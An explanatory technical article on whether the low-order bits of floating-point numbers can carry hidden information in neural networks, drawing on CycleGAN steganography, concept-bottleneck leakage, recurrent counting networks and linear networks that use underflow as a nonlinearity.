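# Low-order floating-point bits as a hidden channel in trained neural networks

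## What low-order bits are and how they could carry a message

A neural network is a long chain of additions and multiplications, which a computer performs on numbers with a fixed number of binary digits. The low-order bits of such a number are its last digits, which affect its value least. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.75 changes it by about 0.00000006. Engineers normally treat differences this small as noise, but one part of a network can in principle use them to pass information to another.

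This matters to anyone who builds a system meant to block some information. A designer may want a speech model to pass on the words but not the speaker's identity, or want a network to compress an image into a few numbers and lose the rest. Such a system has a *sender*, which writes information, a *receiver*, which reads it, and a *bottleneck*, the layer, image or message through which all information from sender to receiver must pass. The problem shows up when the designer removes something from the bottleneck and the receiver does suspiciously well without it. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes an image-translation system that turned an aerial photograph into a street map, then restored black dots on a roof from the map alone, even though the map showed the roof as solid grey. The system had a *hidden channel*, a route for information that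 its designers did not intend.

The remedy depends on how fine the differences are that carry the information, and "fine" has an exact meaning in computer arithmetic.

### How a floating-point number is built

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. It has a sign, an exponent *e* that sets the scale, and a significand (many papers write "mantissa") that holds the digits. The value is

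± 1.f × 2ᵉ

where *f* is the string of stored digits. The digit before the point is always 1 for ordinary numbers, which the standard calls *normal*, so the format does not store it. Sources therefore differ by one when they count digits: Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, list precisions of 24, 11 and 8 bits for the three formats below, and the stored digits number 23, 10 and 7.

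| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Spacing just above 1 | Smallest normal number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 2⁻²³ ≈ 0.00000012 | 2⁻¹²⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 | 2⁻¹⁴ ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 2⁻⁷ ≈ 0.0078 | 2⁻¹²⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |

Readers can check the last two columns in PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, where they are the `eps` and `smallest_normal` attributes of `torch.finfo`.

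Float16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between range and precision. Experiments at Google suggested that training is more sensitive to range than to precision, so bfloat16 keeps the eight exponent bits of float32 and stores fewer digits. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes bfloat16 as the now-dominant training format. Many current networks therefore already pass around numbers with only seven stored binary digits, for reasons unrelated to hidden channels. However, mixed-precision training usually keeps some steps in float32, and a bottleneck may be in one of those steps.

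The *spacing* is the gap between a floating-point number and the next one that the format can represent. In float32 it equals 2ᵉ⁻²³ for every number from 2ᵉ up to 2ᵉ⁺¹, so it doubles at each power of two. Oracle's *Underflow* (2016), a chapter of a programmer's guide, gives float32 gaps of about 0.00000012 at 1, 0.000015 at 128 and nearly nine trillion at 10²⁰. Low-order bits therefore have no fixed absolute size. A difference that an activation (the output of one unit of a network) of 0.75 can represent can be lost to rounding in an activation of 128, where the spacing is 256 times as wide.

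### Rounding, underflow and subnormal numbers

The exact result of an operation is seldom a number the format can represent. Under IEEE 754, the standard that most floating-point hardware follows, the processor by default returns the nearest representable number. If the exact result lies halfway between two such numbers, it returns the one whose last bit is zero. The error is therefore at most half the spacing between adjacent representable numbers. For example, adding 2⁻²⁶ to 0.75 in float32 returns 0.75, because 2⁻²⁶ is only a quarter of the spacing there. The smallest change a sender can make to a single stored number is one full spacing.

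According to Boldo and colleagues, the specialised cores that accelerate machine learning are nowhere near full compliance with the floating-point standard, and their makers often document the arithmetic so poorly that outsiders have to work it out with numerical tests. Two programs that evaluate the same formula can also disagree in the last digits. Qi and colleagues trace a practical problem in training language models to such disagreements. The software that generates text and the software that computes gradients split up and schedule the same operations differently, so they round differently and assign different probabilities to the same words. A message in the last digits would have to survive these differences, and one that a receiver reads perfectly on one machine may be unreadable on another.

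*Underflow* occurs when a result is too close to zero for the format to represent and becomes zero. Float32 has no normal number between zero and 2⁻¹²⁶. IEEE 754 fills this gap with *subnormal numbers*, which have 0 instead of 1 before the point. They are spaced 2⁻¹⁴⁹ apart, so the smaller ones have fewer significant digits. Some processors handle subnormals slowly, so some software replaces every subnormal result with zero, which is called *flushing to zero*. According to OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), TensorFlow at that time flushed to zero in its own operations, while the matrix-multiplication library beneath it kept subnormals. Hardware for bfloat16 may not support subnormals at all.

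With flushing on, the gap between zero and the smallest normal float32 number is 2⁻¹²⁶, while the gap from there to the next number up is 2⁻¹⁴⁹. The first gap is 2²³, or about 8.4 million, times as large as the second. (OpenAI gives the ratio as 2²⁰, which does not fit the format's 23 stored binary digits.) Oracle compares the errors instead. A tiny result is off by at most half the spacing between adjacent numbers if subnormals are kept, but can be off by nearly 2⁻¹²⁶ if they are flushed.

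### Four bits inside one number

A small example shows what a message in the low-order bits looks like. Between 0.5 and 1 the float32 spacing is 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006. Let the visible content of the bottleneck be the number 0.75, and let the sender have a secret number *k* between 0 and 15, which is four bits of information. The sender transmits

z = 0.75 + k × 2⁻²⁴.

For k = 11, z is about 0.75000066. The stored significand of 0.75 is a 1 followed by 22 zeros; that of z is the same except that its last four bits are 1011, which is 11 in binary. Even k = 15 changes the value by only 0.0000009. To six decimal places, the number prints as 0.750000 or 0.750001, and the change is too small to see on a plot.

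The receiver subtracts 0.75 and multiplies by 2²⁴:

(z − 0.75) × 2²⁴ = 11.

The subtraction and the multiplication are both exact, so all four bits are preserved. Sterbenz's 1974 theorem, which Boldo and colleagues prove in a few lines, guarantees that the difference of two floating-point numbers is exact when each is at most twice the other. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent.

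A single linear unit in a neural network can subtract one constant and multiply by another, but the multiplier here, 2²⁴, is about 16.8 million, far larger than a typical weight. Three successive layers that each multiply by 256 would give the same factor, which is more plausible but still a lot of amplification.

The receiver also has to know the visible part to remove it. This is trivial if the visible part is a constant such as 0.75. If it varies, the sender can write *v* into one component of the bottleneck and v + k × 2⁻²⁴ into another, and the receiver can take the difference (as long as both numbers stay between 0.5 and 1). A receiver that can round can instead round the number to a coarser format and subtract the result from the original, which leaves the fine digits as usable data. Numerical programmers use this technique deliberately. *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and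 FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (2026), a paper on high-precision matrix multiplication with low-precision hardware, relies on splitting a float32 value into bfloat16 pieces by repeatedly rounding to bfloat16 and subtracting the rounded part.

Casting z to float16 erases the message. Float16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) apart, and all sixteen possible values of z round to 0.75. The receiver then computes zero whatever *k* was. The erasure is complete partly because float16 represents 0.75 exactly. If the visible part were almost exactly halfway between two float16 numbers, *k* could determine whether the cast rounds up or down. At most one bit of the message would then survive, as a difference 8,192 times as large as the original step.

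### Small signals, last-bit messages and rounding as computation

Discussions of "information in the floating-point noise" tend to run together three things that behave differently and call for different remedies.

A *small signal* is a pattern that is faint compared with the visible content but far larger than rounding error. The signal in the CycleGAN maps is an example. Its amplitude is on the order of 3 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, or about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. For values between 0.5 and 1, that is nearly 200,000 float32 spacings or 24 float16 spacings, so the cast that erased the four-bit message would leave this signal almost intact. People miss it because the human eye detects such small differences poorly, not because of the number format.

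A *last-bit message* occupies the final digits of the significand, as the four bits above do. The differences that carry it are a few spacings wide, and a modest cut in precision removes most or all of it. The example shows that the format has room for such a message and that simple arithmetic can read it, but not that training produces one. Ordinary performance often seems not to depend on these digits. Qi and colleagues ran a small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and it scored 28.4 in float32, 30.9 in float16 and 29.9 in bfloat16. The model hardly needs the sixteen digits that bfloat16 drops to solve these problems. However, the comparison was not a search for hidden channels, and the model has no bottleneck from which anyone had tried to remove information.

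*Rounding as computation* uses the difference between computer arithmetic and exact arithmetic, and need not involve a message. For example, multiplying a number x by 2⁻¹²⁶ and then by 2¹²⁶ leaves it unchanged in exact arithmetic. In float32 with flushing to zero, any x of magnitude below 1 underflows at the first multiplication and ends up as zero, while larger values are unchanged. The two linear steps therefore produce a threshold, the sort of nonlinear operation that networks normally get from a dedicated function between layers. OpenAI's post reports a network of purely linear layers that classified handwritten digits with the help of this effect. With subnormals switched on, the same multiplications only round small values of x to a multiple of 2⁻²³, which removes the threshold, so the behaviour of such a network can depend on a compiler setting.

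Whether a difference is a small signal or a last-bit message depends on the number format. For values between 0.5 and 1, one brightness level out of 256 is 65,536 times the spacing between adjacent values in float32, and exactly equal to the spacing in bfloat16. Moving a system from float32 to bfloat16 therefore brings the same signal close to the last bit. The useful comparison is always between the size of the difference and the spacing at that point in the network.

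### How a sender and a receiver come to share a code

A code can appear without anyone intending it. When a designer trains a sender and receiver together, training adjusts both to reduce a single measure of error (the *loss*) at the receiver's output, and any pair of changes that helps the receiver lowers the loss.

A model with two adjustable numbers makes this concrete. Let the sender write z = v + εk, where *v* is the visible part, *k* the information that the designer hoped to remove and ε the strength with which it leaks. Let the receiver compute g(z − v), where *g* is its amplification, and let the loss be small when the output is close to *k*:

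L = ½(gεk − k)².

The loss vanishes whenever gε = 1. Its derivatives are

∂L/∂g = εk²(gε − 1) and ∂L/∂ε = gk²(gε − 1).

If ε and *g* both start out small and positive, both derivatives are negative, so training increases both. A slight leak makes amplification useful, and vice versa. If the designer adds a penalty for visible changes in z, ε stays small but *g* can grow to compensate, so the channel becomes harder to see but stays open. A leak of 0.01 needs an amplification of 100, and a leak of 2⁻²⁴ needs 16.8 million.

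Chu and colleagues observed something like this growing amplification. As their system trained, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make the receiver draw a chosen photograph. They interpreted this as the receiver cooperating with the sender.

The same formulas give a reason to expect training to stop well short of using the last bits. The derivative with respect to *g* is proportional to ε, so a fainter leak produces a weaker push towards the amplification that would make it readable, and at ε = 2⁻²⁴ the push is very small. This argument is weaker for some common training methods, which rescale each derivative by its recent size, and two numbers are a poor stand-in for a network with millions of weights. Still, it seems right to assume by default that a hidden channel found in a trained system is a small signal rather than one carried in the last bits.

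What training can find also depends on how it obtains its derivatives. *Backpropagation*, the standard method, computes the gradient (the derivatives of the loss with respect to all the weights) by applying the chain rule to the network's formulas. Every sum and product in those formulas is exact, so the gradient doesn't reflect rounding unless the programmer builds it in. *Evolution strategies* instead try many random changes to the weights, run the network with each, and estimate the gradient from the measured results. Rounding and underflow occur in those runs, so they affect the estimate.

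In the two-number model, if εk is less than half a spacing, z rounds back to *v* and the receiver gets nothing. The gradient from backpropagation still points toward a larger ε, because the formulas it is computed from leave out rounding, so training keeps raising ε until the leak exceeds the rounding error. An evolution strategy measures no effect if its random changes are too small to lift εk over the threshold. Evolution strategies have the advantage when a network uses rounding to compute. The formulas of a purely linear network contain no threshold for backpropagation to differentiate, which is why OpenAI turned to evolution strategies. But reading a last-bit message takes only a subtraction and a multiplication, which the formulas already describe, so a system trained in the ordinary way could still develop one even though backpropagation ignores rounding.

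## Information that training has hidden in small differences

Researchers have found hidden channels in an image translator, in classifiers designed to be easy to explain, and in small recurrent networks. All of these systems learned by ordinary gradient descent, and none was trained to develop a code. In the image translator, the differences that carry the information are about a hundredth of full scale. In the most extreme recurrent network, they are a few millionths, judging by its published contraction rate, which is still about a hundred times the spacing between adjacent float32 values.

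### A street map that carries a photograph

CycleGAN, the system that restored the dots on the grey roof, translates between two kinds of picture without needing matched pairs. Chu and colleagues trained it for 500 epochs (passes through the training set) on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One generator, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. Two more networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated pictures from real ones, which pushes the generators towards realistic output. The discriminators alone would accept any plausible map for any photograph, so the designers added a *cycle-consistency loss*:

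‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph and y a map. The loss is small when a picture survives the round trip through both generators.

The designers hoped that this would force F to draw the right map. But many photographs share one correct map, because a street map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. Reconstructing a photograph perfectly therefore requires information that a correct map lacks, and the loss rewards the generators for passing that information through the map anyway. F acts as a sender, G as a receiver and the map as a bottleneck between them. Chu and colleagues saw details disappear in the map and reappear in the reconstruction for nearly every photograph they tried, and in models trained on other datasets too. When they increased the local contrast of a generated map, areas that had looked flat showed a fine texture that was absent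 from a real map treated the same way.

To find out how fine the signal was, they added random noise z to the map and measured how much the reconstructed photograph changed:

V = E ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖₁

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all pixels, and E is the average over 50 photographs. The researchers varied the noise's standard deviation, ε, and its spatial correlation, σ, which sets how smoothly the noise changes from one pixel to the next.

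V came close to its maximum as soon as ε reached 3/256, the three brightness levels mentioned earlier, so noise too faint to see does nearly all the damage that noise can do. V fell quickly to its minimum once σ reached 2, so smooth changes, including most of what a person would recognise as the map, have little effect on the receiver. The signal therefore has a small amplitude and varies over very short distances in the picture. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Because JPEG compression discards fine spatial texture first, this result supports the finding about distance more than the one about amplitude.

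This threshold is evidence that the main signal is not a last-bit message. If the reconstruction had depended on differences a few float32 spacings wide, noise of about 0.0000001 would have ruined it, and V would have levelled off at a noise level about 100,000 times lower than it did. A faint last-bit message could also be present without contributing much to V, but nothing in the study suggests one.

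To study how the code is organised, Chu and colleagues pasted a tree into a grass field at two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees with no unexpected artefacts, so G behaves almost linearly for small changes. The same change added to a different map did not always produce a tree and sometimes produced artefacts, which means the code depends on the visible content around it. The change to the map also spread well beyond the tree, but G could still draw the tree after they masked the distant pixels.

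"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" explains how the channel arose by comparing it to *adversarial examples*, inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network produce a chosen output. In one experiment, the researchers froze G, the network that turns maps into photographs, and picked a target photograph x\*. Starting from an unrelated map, they used gradient descent to find a map y that minimised ‖G(y) − x\*‖. Almost any starting map worked, and the result looked identical to it. The cycle-consistency loss contains a term of the same form, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, where F is the network that turns photographs into maps. Training adjusts the weights of F, whereas the search adjusted the pixels of a single map. Training can therefore be seen as a continual attack on G in which F learns to generate the adversarial maps.

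G learns from the same loss as F, so training makes it easier to attack, whereas in an ordinary attack the target network is fixed or its owner trains it to resist. The search shows directly that G is vulnerable. Chu and colleagues infer that F learned to exploit this vulnerability. They call the inference nearly certain, and the noise curve supports it.

They suggested giving the leftover information its own place, such as a fourth image channel added to the map, so that the generators would not have to hide it. An experiment on a different kind of model, described below, gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough.

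### Concept probabilities that carry the label

A *concept bottleneck model* is a classifier built so that people can follow its reasoning. A first network, the concept encoder, turns an input into scores for concepts that people have named, such as "black wings". A second network, the label predictor, receives only those scores and predicts the label, such as the species of a bird. Each score is usually a probability such as 0.93, called a *soft* concept, whereas a *hard* concept is just yes or no. A yes or no takes only one bit, so the rest of a soft concept's bits have room for other information.

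Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a label predictor can extract useful information from concept probabilities even when the concepts are irrelevant to the task. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images and balanced the remaining odd and even digits. The task was to decide whether a digit was odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts are false for every image, so a predictor given their true values could only guess and would be right half the time. A predictor given the encoder's probabilities was right 69% of the time.

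Mahinpei and colleagues trained the encoder on the concepts alone, then froze it and trained the predictor on its output, so the encoder never received a gradient from the odd-or-even task. The encoder and predictor therefore didn't adapt to each other as sender and receiver, and only the predictor learned to use the hidden information. The encoder's output contained that information because the probability it assigns to a four depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and a seven and a zero can lie at quite different distances. The two concept outputs correlated at −0.72 and −0.67 with the direction along which the images vary most, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Training the encoder separately therefore does not guarantee that a bottleneck carries only the intended concepts.

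*Mutual information* gives a way to state the size of such a leak. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the label, c the hard concepts, ĉ the soft ones, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the digit experiment the hard concepts never vary, so H(y | c) is one full bit. A predictor that is right 69% of the time leaves at most 0.89 bits of uncertainty. The two probabilities therefore leaked at least 0.11 bits per image.

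Training the encoder and predictor together can make the leak much larger. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent quantities, x, y and z, and made the label positive when at least two were positive. The bottleneck had only two scores, one for "x is positive" and one for "y is positive". When x and y have the same sign, they determine the label. Otherwise, the label depends entirely on z, which had no score.

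The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best possible AUC with the two hard concepts is 0.875, and a network that received them reached it. That network also reached the best possible accuracy, which is 75%, though the paper gives it as about 83%. The jointly trained model reached an AUC of 0.999. The hard concepts leave an average of half a bit of uncertainty about the label, and the two soft scores must have supplied most of the missing information. Each score still identified its own concept with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98, so a check of concept accuracy would have revealed little.

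In the same setting, the team tried something like the fourth image channel by adding a third score with no assigned concept, where the information about z could go. It did not reliably go there: across repeated runs, the extra score predicted the sign of z with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4. The scores for x and y still predicted it at 0.68 and 0.69, down from about 0.75 without the extra score. An image translator is a different system and might behave better, but spare capacity alone evidently doesn't move hidden information out of the places where training has put it. In a model trained on digits, Mahinpei and colleagues also tried forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated. Because uncorrelated quantities can still be strongly dependent, every concept could still be predicted from every part of the bottleneck.

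Mahinpei and colleagues measured accuracy rather than the size of the differences, so we can only partly say how small the differences are. The probabilities come from the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If its input is −10 for one image and −12 for another, the probabilities are about 0.000045 and 0.000006. A human reader would take both as "no", but they differ by a factor of seven, and even bfloat16 can distinguish them. With inputs of +10 and +12, the probabilities are about 0.999955 and 0.999994. These differ by the same amount, about 660 float32 spacings, but bfloat16 rounds both to 1. Whether such a leak survives a cast to bfloat16 therefore depends on whether the encoder is confident of a "no" or a "yes".

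A receiver needs large weights to use gaps this small, so most of the usable information probably comes from less extreme probabilities. Another of the team's experiments is consistent with this. On synthetic data where hard concepts allowed 74.5% accuracy, a predictor that read the encoder's outputs before a sigmoid reached 95.9%, and one that read them after the sigmoid reached 89.5%. The sigmoid made the leaked information harder to use but left most of it in place. Concept leakage is best regarded as a small signal, though often not a very small one, and people overlook it because they read the score as a yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that, on data where the concepts carried no information about the label, accuracy fell to near 0.5 when hard concepts replaced the soft ones.

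*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) questions the premise that leakage is bad. It credits two 2025 papers, by Parisini and colleagues and by Makonnen and colleagues, with separating two forms of leakage. In *inter-concept leakage*, the score for one concept carries more information about another concept than the true labels would, as the score for x did about z. In *task leakage*, a score carries more information about the final label than its own concept does, as in the digit experiment. Both are defined as inequalities between amounts of mutual information, which researchers can only estimate when the scores are continuous.

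Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. A list of concepts is rarely complete, and a classifier that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for "scales" must either leak or lose accuracy. On a dataset of bird photographs, performance fell further in the models that restricted leakage when concepts were missing. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that, with a suitable training objective, a leaky model can still respond correctly when an expert overrides its concept scores. This is a reasonable defence of leakage where the purpose is explanation, but it does not help a designer who needs the bottleneck to keep information from the receiver, because the argument depends on that information getting through.

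### A count stored in ever finer digits

The closest known case to a learned use of low-order digits comes from much older and smaller systems. A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a short list of numbers, called its *state*, at each step. Anything the network retains about earlier symbols has to be in the state.

Researchers often test recurrent networks on the language aⁿbⁿ, the strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. To predict where a string ends, the network must keep track of how many a's it has read. In a simple recurrent network, each number in the state passes through a squashing function that keeps it between fixed limits, so the count can't be stored as a number that keeps growing, but the network can store it as a distance that shrinks with each a.

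Let h be one number in the state, and let each a move it closer to a resting point h\*:

h_new − h\* = λ (h − h\*), with |λ| < 1.

After n a's, the state's distance from h\* is |λ|ⁿ times its starting value. If each b then multiplies the distance by 1/λ, n b's return it to its starting value, and an output unit can detect when the state crosses a threshold.

With λ = ½, a resting point of 0.5 and a starting value of 1, the successive states are 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, or 0.11, 0.101 and 0.1001 in binary. The last 1 moves one place to the right with each a, so its position gives the number of a's so far. In float32 it reaches the final bit after 23 a's. The next a produces an exact tie, which the processor rounds to 0.5, and no number of b's can then recover the count.

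The resting point has to be away from zero for this limit to apply. If h\* were 0, the exponent would absorb the shrinking and the count could continue until underflow. For a starting distance d and a spacing δ at the resting point, the longest count is roughly

n = ln(d/δ) / ln(1/|λ|).

The table gives this limit for d = 0.5 and a resting point between 0.5 and 1. The rates 0.637 and 0.7095 come from trained networks.

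| Contraction rate \|λ\| | Longest count in float32 | In float16 | In bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.637 | 35 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.7095 | 46 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 151 | 65 | 46 |

Gradient training does produce this mechanism. In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) trained 20 networks with two hidden units each on strings up to n = 11. They found a pair of oscillators, rather than the unit they had expected, whose activation would rise steadily with the number of a's. While the network reads a's, one unit oscillates around a resting point in ever smaller steps, and when the b's arrive, the other unit oscillates in growing steps. They compared this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind. In *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) developed the analysis further and explained that the network can count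 up and down because the rate of convergence in one phase matches the rate of divergence in the other.

*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), a technical report from the University of California, San Diego, gives the contraction and expansion rates for individual networks. One network, with rates of −0.7095 and −1.455, predicted strings correctly up to n = 16. Another, with rates of −0.637 and −1.536, reached n = 25. The minus signs reflect the oscillation. Two networks that reached only n = 7 and n = 8 had rates that were far from reciprocal.

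These rates give an estimate of how small the stored differences were. For the network that reached 16, the distance shrinks to 0.7095¹⁶, or about 0.004, of its starting value. A starting distance of 0.5 therefore becomes about 0.002, or some 35,000 float32 spacings. For the network that reached 25, the same calculation gives about 0.000006, or roughly a hundred spacings. A change of that size affects around the seventh bit from the end of a float32 significand, which both 16-bit formats drop. According to the table, this network should lose count after about 15 if its state is rounded to float16 at every step.

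The estimate assumes a starting distance from the resting points, and it applies rates that describe behaviour close to those points to the first few steps, which start further away. It is also calculated from reported rates, not from a test of which digits the network used. Still, it is the best evidence that gradient training can push information towards the last digits of float32, although by this estimate the information does not reach them.

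These networks probably stopped counting where they did because their learned weights were inexact, not because the number format lacked precision. A perfect counter needs rates whose product is exactly 1. The first network's product is about 1.032, which compounds to an error factor of 1.66 after 16 a's and 16 b's. The second's is about 0.978, which compounds to 0.58 after 25 of each. In both cases the accumulated error is a little more than one step of the count, which is about where a network should start to miscount. Rounding matters much less, since in float32 a rounding error made by the second network at the turning point would grow about 46,000-fold over 25 b's and still reach only around 0.001.

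Training struggles to make these networks more exact because the solution lies close to a boundary in the units' behaviour. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, review experiments in which networks repeatedly found the solution and lost it again. In the runs by Wiles and Elman, one network reached n = 18 after two million training symbols (their discussion gives 21), but after three million none could handle strings longer than n = 11. To oscillate enough times, a network needs one unit just on the converging side of the boundary, at λ = −1, and the other just on the diverging side. A slight change in the weights can move a unit across the boundary and reverse its behaviour. The gradient is also erratic near the boundary, and eventually a large step moves the weights away from the solution.

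Wiles and Elman extended the range to n = 85 by adjusting the weights by hand. Other researchers used hill-climbing, which makes a random change to the weights and keeps it only if the network then predicts better. This method learned the task stably and reached n = 49. Like an evolution strategy, it takes rounding into account. But a longer count does not necessarily mean finer digits, because the distance shrinks slowly when the weights are close to the boundary. At a rate of 0.9, it is still about 0.003 after 49 steps.

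Noise limits these networks in the same way as rounding does. Wiles and colleagues point out that the networks need ever finer distinctions to process longer strings, so random fluctuations in the state make errors gradually more likely as n increases. They cite theoretical work showing that no such network with noise can handle aⁿbⁿ reliably for all n.

A network designed by hand can store information down to the last bit of a number. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) discusses Siegelmann's proof that a recurrent network with unlimited precision can simulate any computer. Her construction keeps a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first, inside a single number g. To push a 0, it computes g/4 + 1/4, which shifts everything already on the stack two binary places down. Weiss and colleagues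 say that float32 allows roughly 15 such pushes, but starting from g = 0 and rounding to the nearest float32 number, the value stops changing after the twelfth. They think training by backpropagation is unlikely to produce such delicate constructions.

Their own experiments indicate what training does when the architecture offers an easier way to count. They trained two common recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU, on aⁿbⁿ up to n = 100. An LSTM has a memory cell that can add or subtract 1 at each step without squashing the result, whereas a GRU averages old and new values, which keeps its state between −1 and 1.

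The LSTM learned to count by addition and generalised well up to n = 256. It failed beyond that because its steps were slightly uneven, for instance adding 0.99 for each a but subtracting 0.98 for each b. The GRU started accepting strings with one extra b at n = 39, well within its training range. On random test strings, the LSTM was right every time and the GRU was right 87.0% of the time.

An LSTM that counts by ones keeps 256 and 257 one unit apart, which is 32,768 float32 spacings at that size. Gradient descent stored the count in large differences when the state could grow, but in small ones in the simple networks, whose state is bounded. Weiss and colleagues note that a GRU could count within its bounds by dividing a number by a constant at every symbol, which is also a form of contraction, but they found no clear counting dimension in the GRUs they trained.

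## Networks that compute with rounding and underflow

In the recurrent networks above, rounding only limits how high the state can count, but in other networks it can supply a missing nonlinearity. In exact arithmetic, a stack of purely linear layers is no more powerful than one linear layer. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding lets such a stack compute nonlinear functions. Limiting a receiver to linear layers therefore may not make it too simple to decode a hidden message.

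### How a linear network stops being linear

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, called a bias. Two such layers in a row give

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is again a single linear layer. Designers therefore put a nonlinear *activation function* between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero.

The equation assumes exact arithmetic. The standard example of something a linear formula cannot compute is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Take two inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, and evaluate this expression in float16:

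x + y − 2 × [(0.5x + 0.5y + 1024) − 1024].

In exact arithmetic, the two 1024s cancel and the expression is zero for any x and y. In float16, however, the numbers from 1024 to 2048 are spaced 1 apart. If exactly one input is 1, the inner sum is 1024.5, a tie, which the processor rounds to 1024. The bracket is then 0 and the result is 1. If both inputs are 1, the inner sum is 1025, so the bracket is 1 and the result is 0. Two zeros also give 0, so the expression computes exclusive or using only additions and multiplications by constants.

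The constant must be large enough that the spacing between adjacent floating-point numbers is 1. In bfloat16, 128 is enough, while float32 needs 2²³, or about 8.4 million. At lower precision, weights closer to ordinary size can produce this effect.

### Underflow as an activation function

The 2017 OpenAI post by Jakob Foerster describes a network that gets its nonlinearity from underflow. Its three linear layers turn the 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into 512 numbers, then 512 more, then ten scores, one for each digit. The code divides the first layer's output by 2¹²⁵ and multiplies the final scores by 2¹²⁵, which would have no effect in exact arithmetic. Between these two steps, an activation that would otherwise be 1 is about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸, twice the smallest normal float32 number.

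Because TensorFlow's own operations flushed subnormal results to zero, each of the 512 units in the first layer computes, measured at the ordinary scale,

T(u) = 0 if |u| < ½, and T(u) = u otherwise,

where u is what the unit would have output in exact arithmetic. This function has a dead zone around zero and a jump at each end, which makes it a usable activation function. The second layer and the final scores pass through the same dead zone, and so do the biases of the last two layers, since the code divides those by 2¹²⁵ as well. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the random starting weights put roughly 70% of the first layer's outputs inside the dead zone for a typical image, so the threshold has a large effect from the beginning of training.

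The distributive and associative laws of arithmetic fail at this scale. Suppose *min* is the smallest normal number, 2⁻¹²⁶, and a = 0.4 min, b = 0.5 min and c = 1/min. The sum a + b is 0.9 min, which flushes to zero, so (a + b) × c = 0, but a × c + b × c = 0.9. This example from the post works only on a processor that flushes subnormal results but accepts subnormal inputs, because a and b are subnormal. Another example from the post has only normal inputs, with a = 2.5 min, b = −1.6 min and c = min. Adding a and b first gives 0.9 min, which flushes to zero, and adding c then gives min. Adding b and c first gives −0.6 min, which also flushes to zero, and adding a then gives 2.5 min. The exact answer is 1.9 min.

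Foerster trained the network with evolution strategies, whose measurements include the flushing. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, write the gradient that this method estimates as

∇J(μ) = (1/σ) E[v · f(μ + σv)],

where μ stands for the current weights, f for the measured performance, v for a random direction and σ for the size of the random changes.

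A single weight w shows how evolution strategies differ from backpropagation. Suppose the unit's input is 1, its output is T(w) and a larger output is better. Backpropagation differentiates the formula, in which the scaling factors cancel, so it gives a derivative of 1 for every w. With σ = 0.1, evolution strategies give an average estimate of 0.0007 at w = 0.1, 0.29 at w = 0.3 and 2.1 at w = 0.45. The estimate is close to zero deep inside the dead zone, where almost no random change to w crosses the jump, and large near the edge, where many do.

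Foerster trained a deep linear network with backpropagation, and it classified 94% of the training images and 92% of the test images correctly. The same network reached over 99% and 96.7% when its activations were scaled down and it was trained with evolution strategies. The post reports no run of evolution strategies at the ordinary scale, so the effects of the training method and the scale can't be separated from these results. It also gives only one figure for each case, without showing how much the results vary between runs.

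The missing control is not a major gap, because a truly linear network, however it is trained, cannot do better than the best linear classifier. Linear classifiers reach about 92% accuracy on the MNIST test images. A better training method might improve on that slightly, but it could hardly cut the errors from 8% to 3.3%, or raise training accuracy from 94% to over 99%. The network must have used something nonlinear, and the dead zone is the only candidate in the code.

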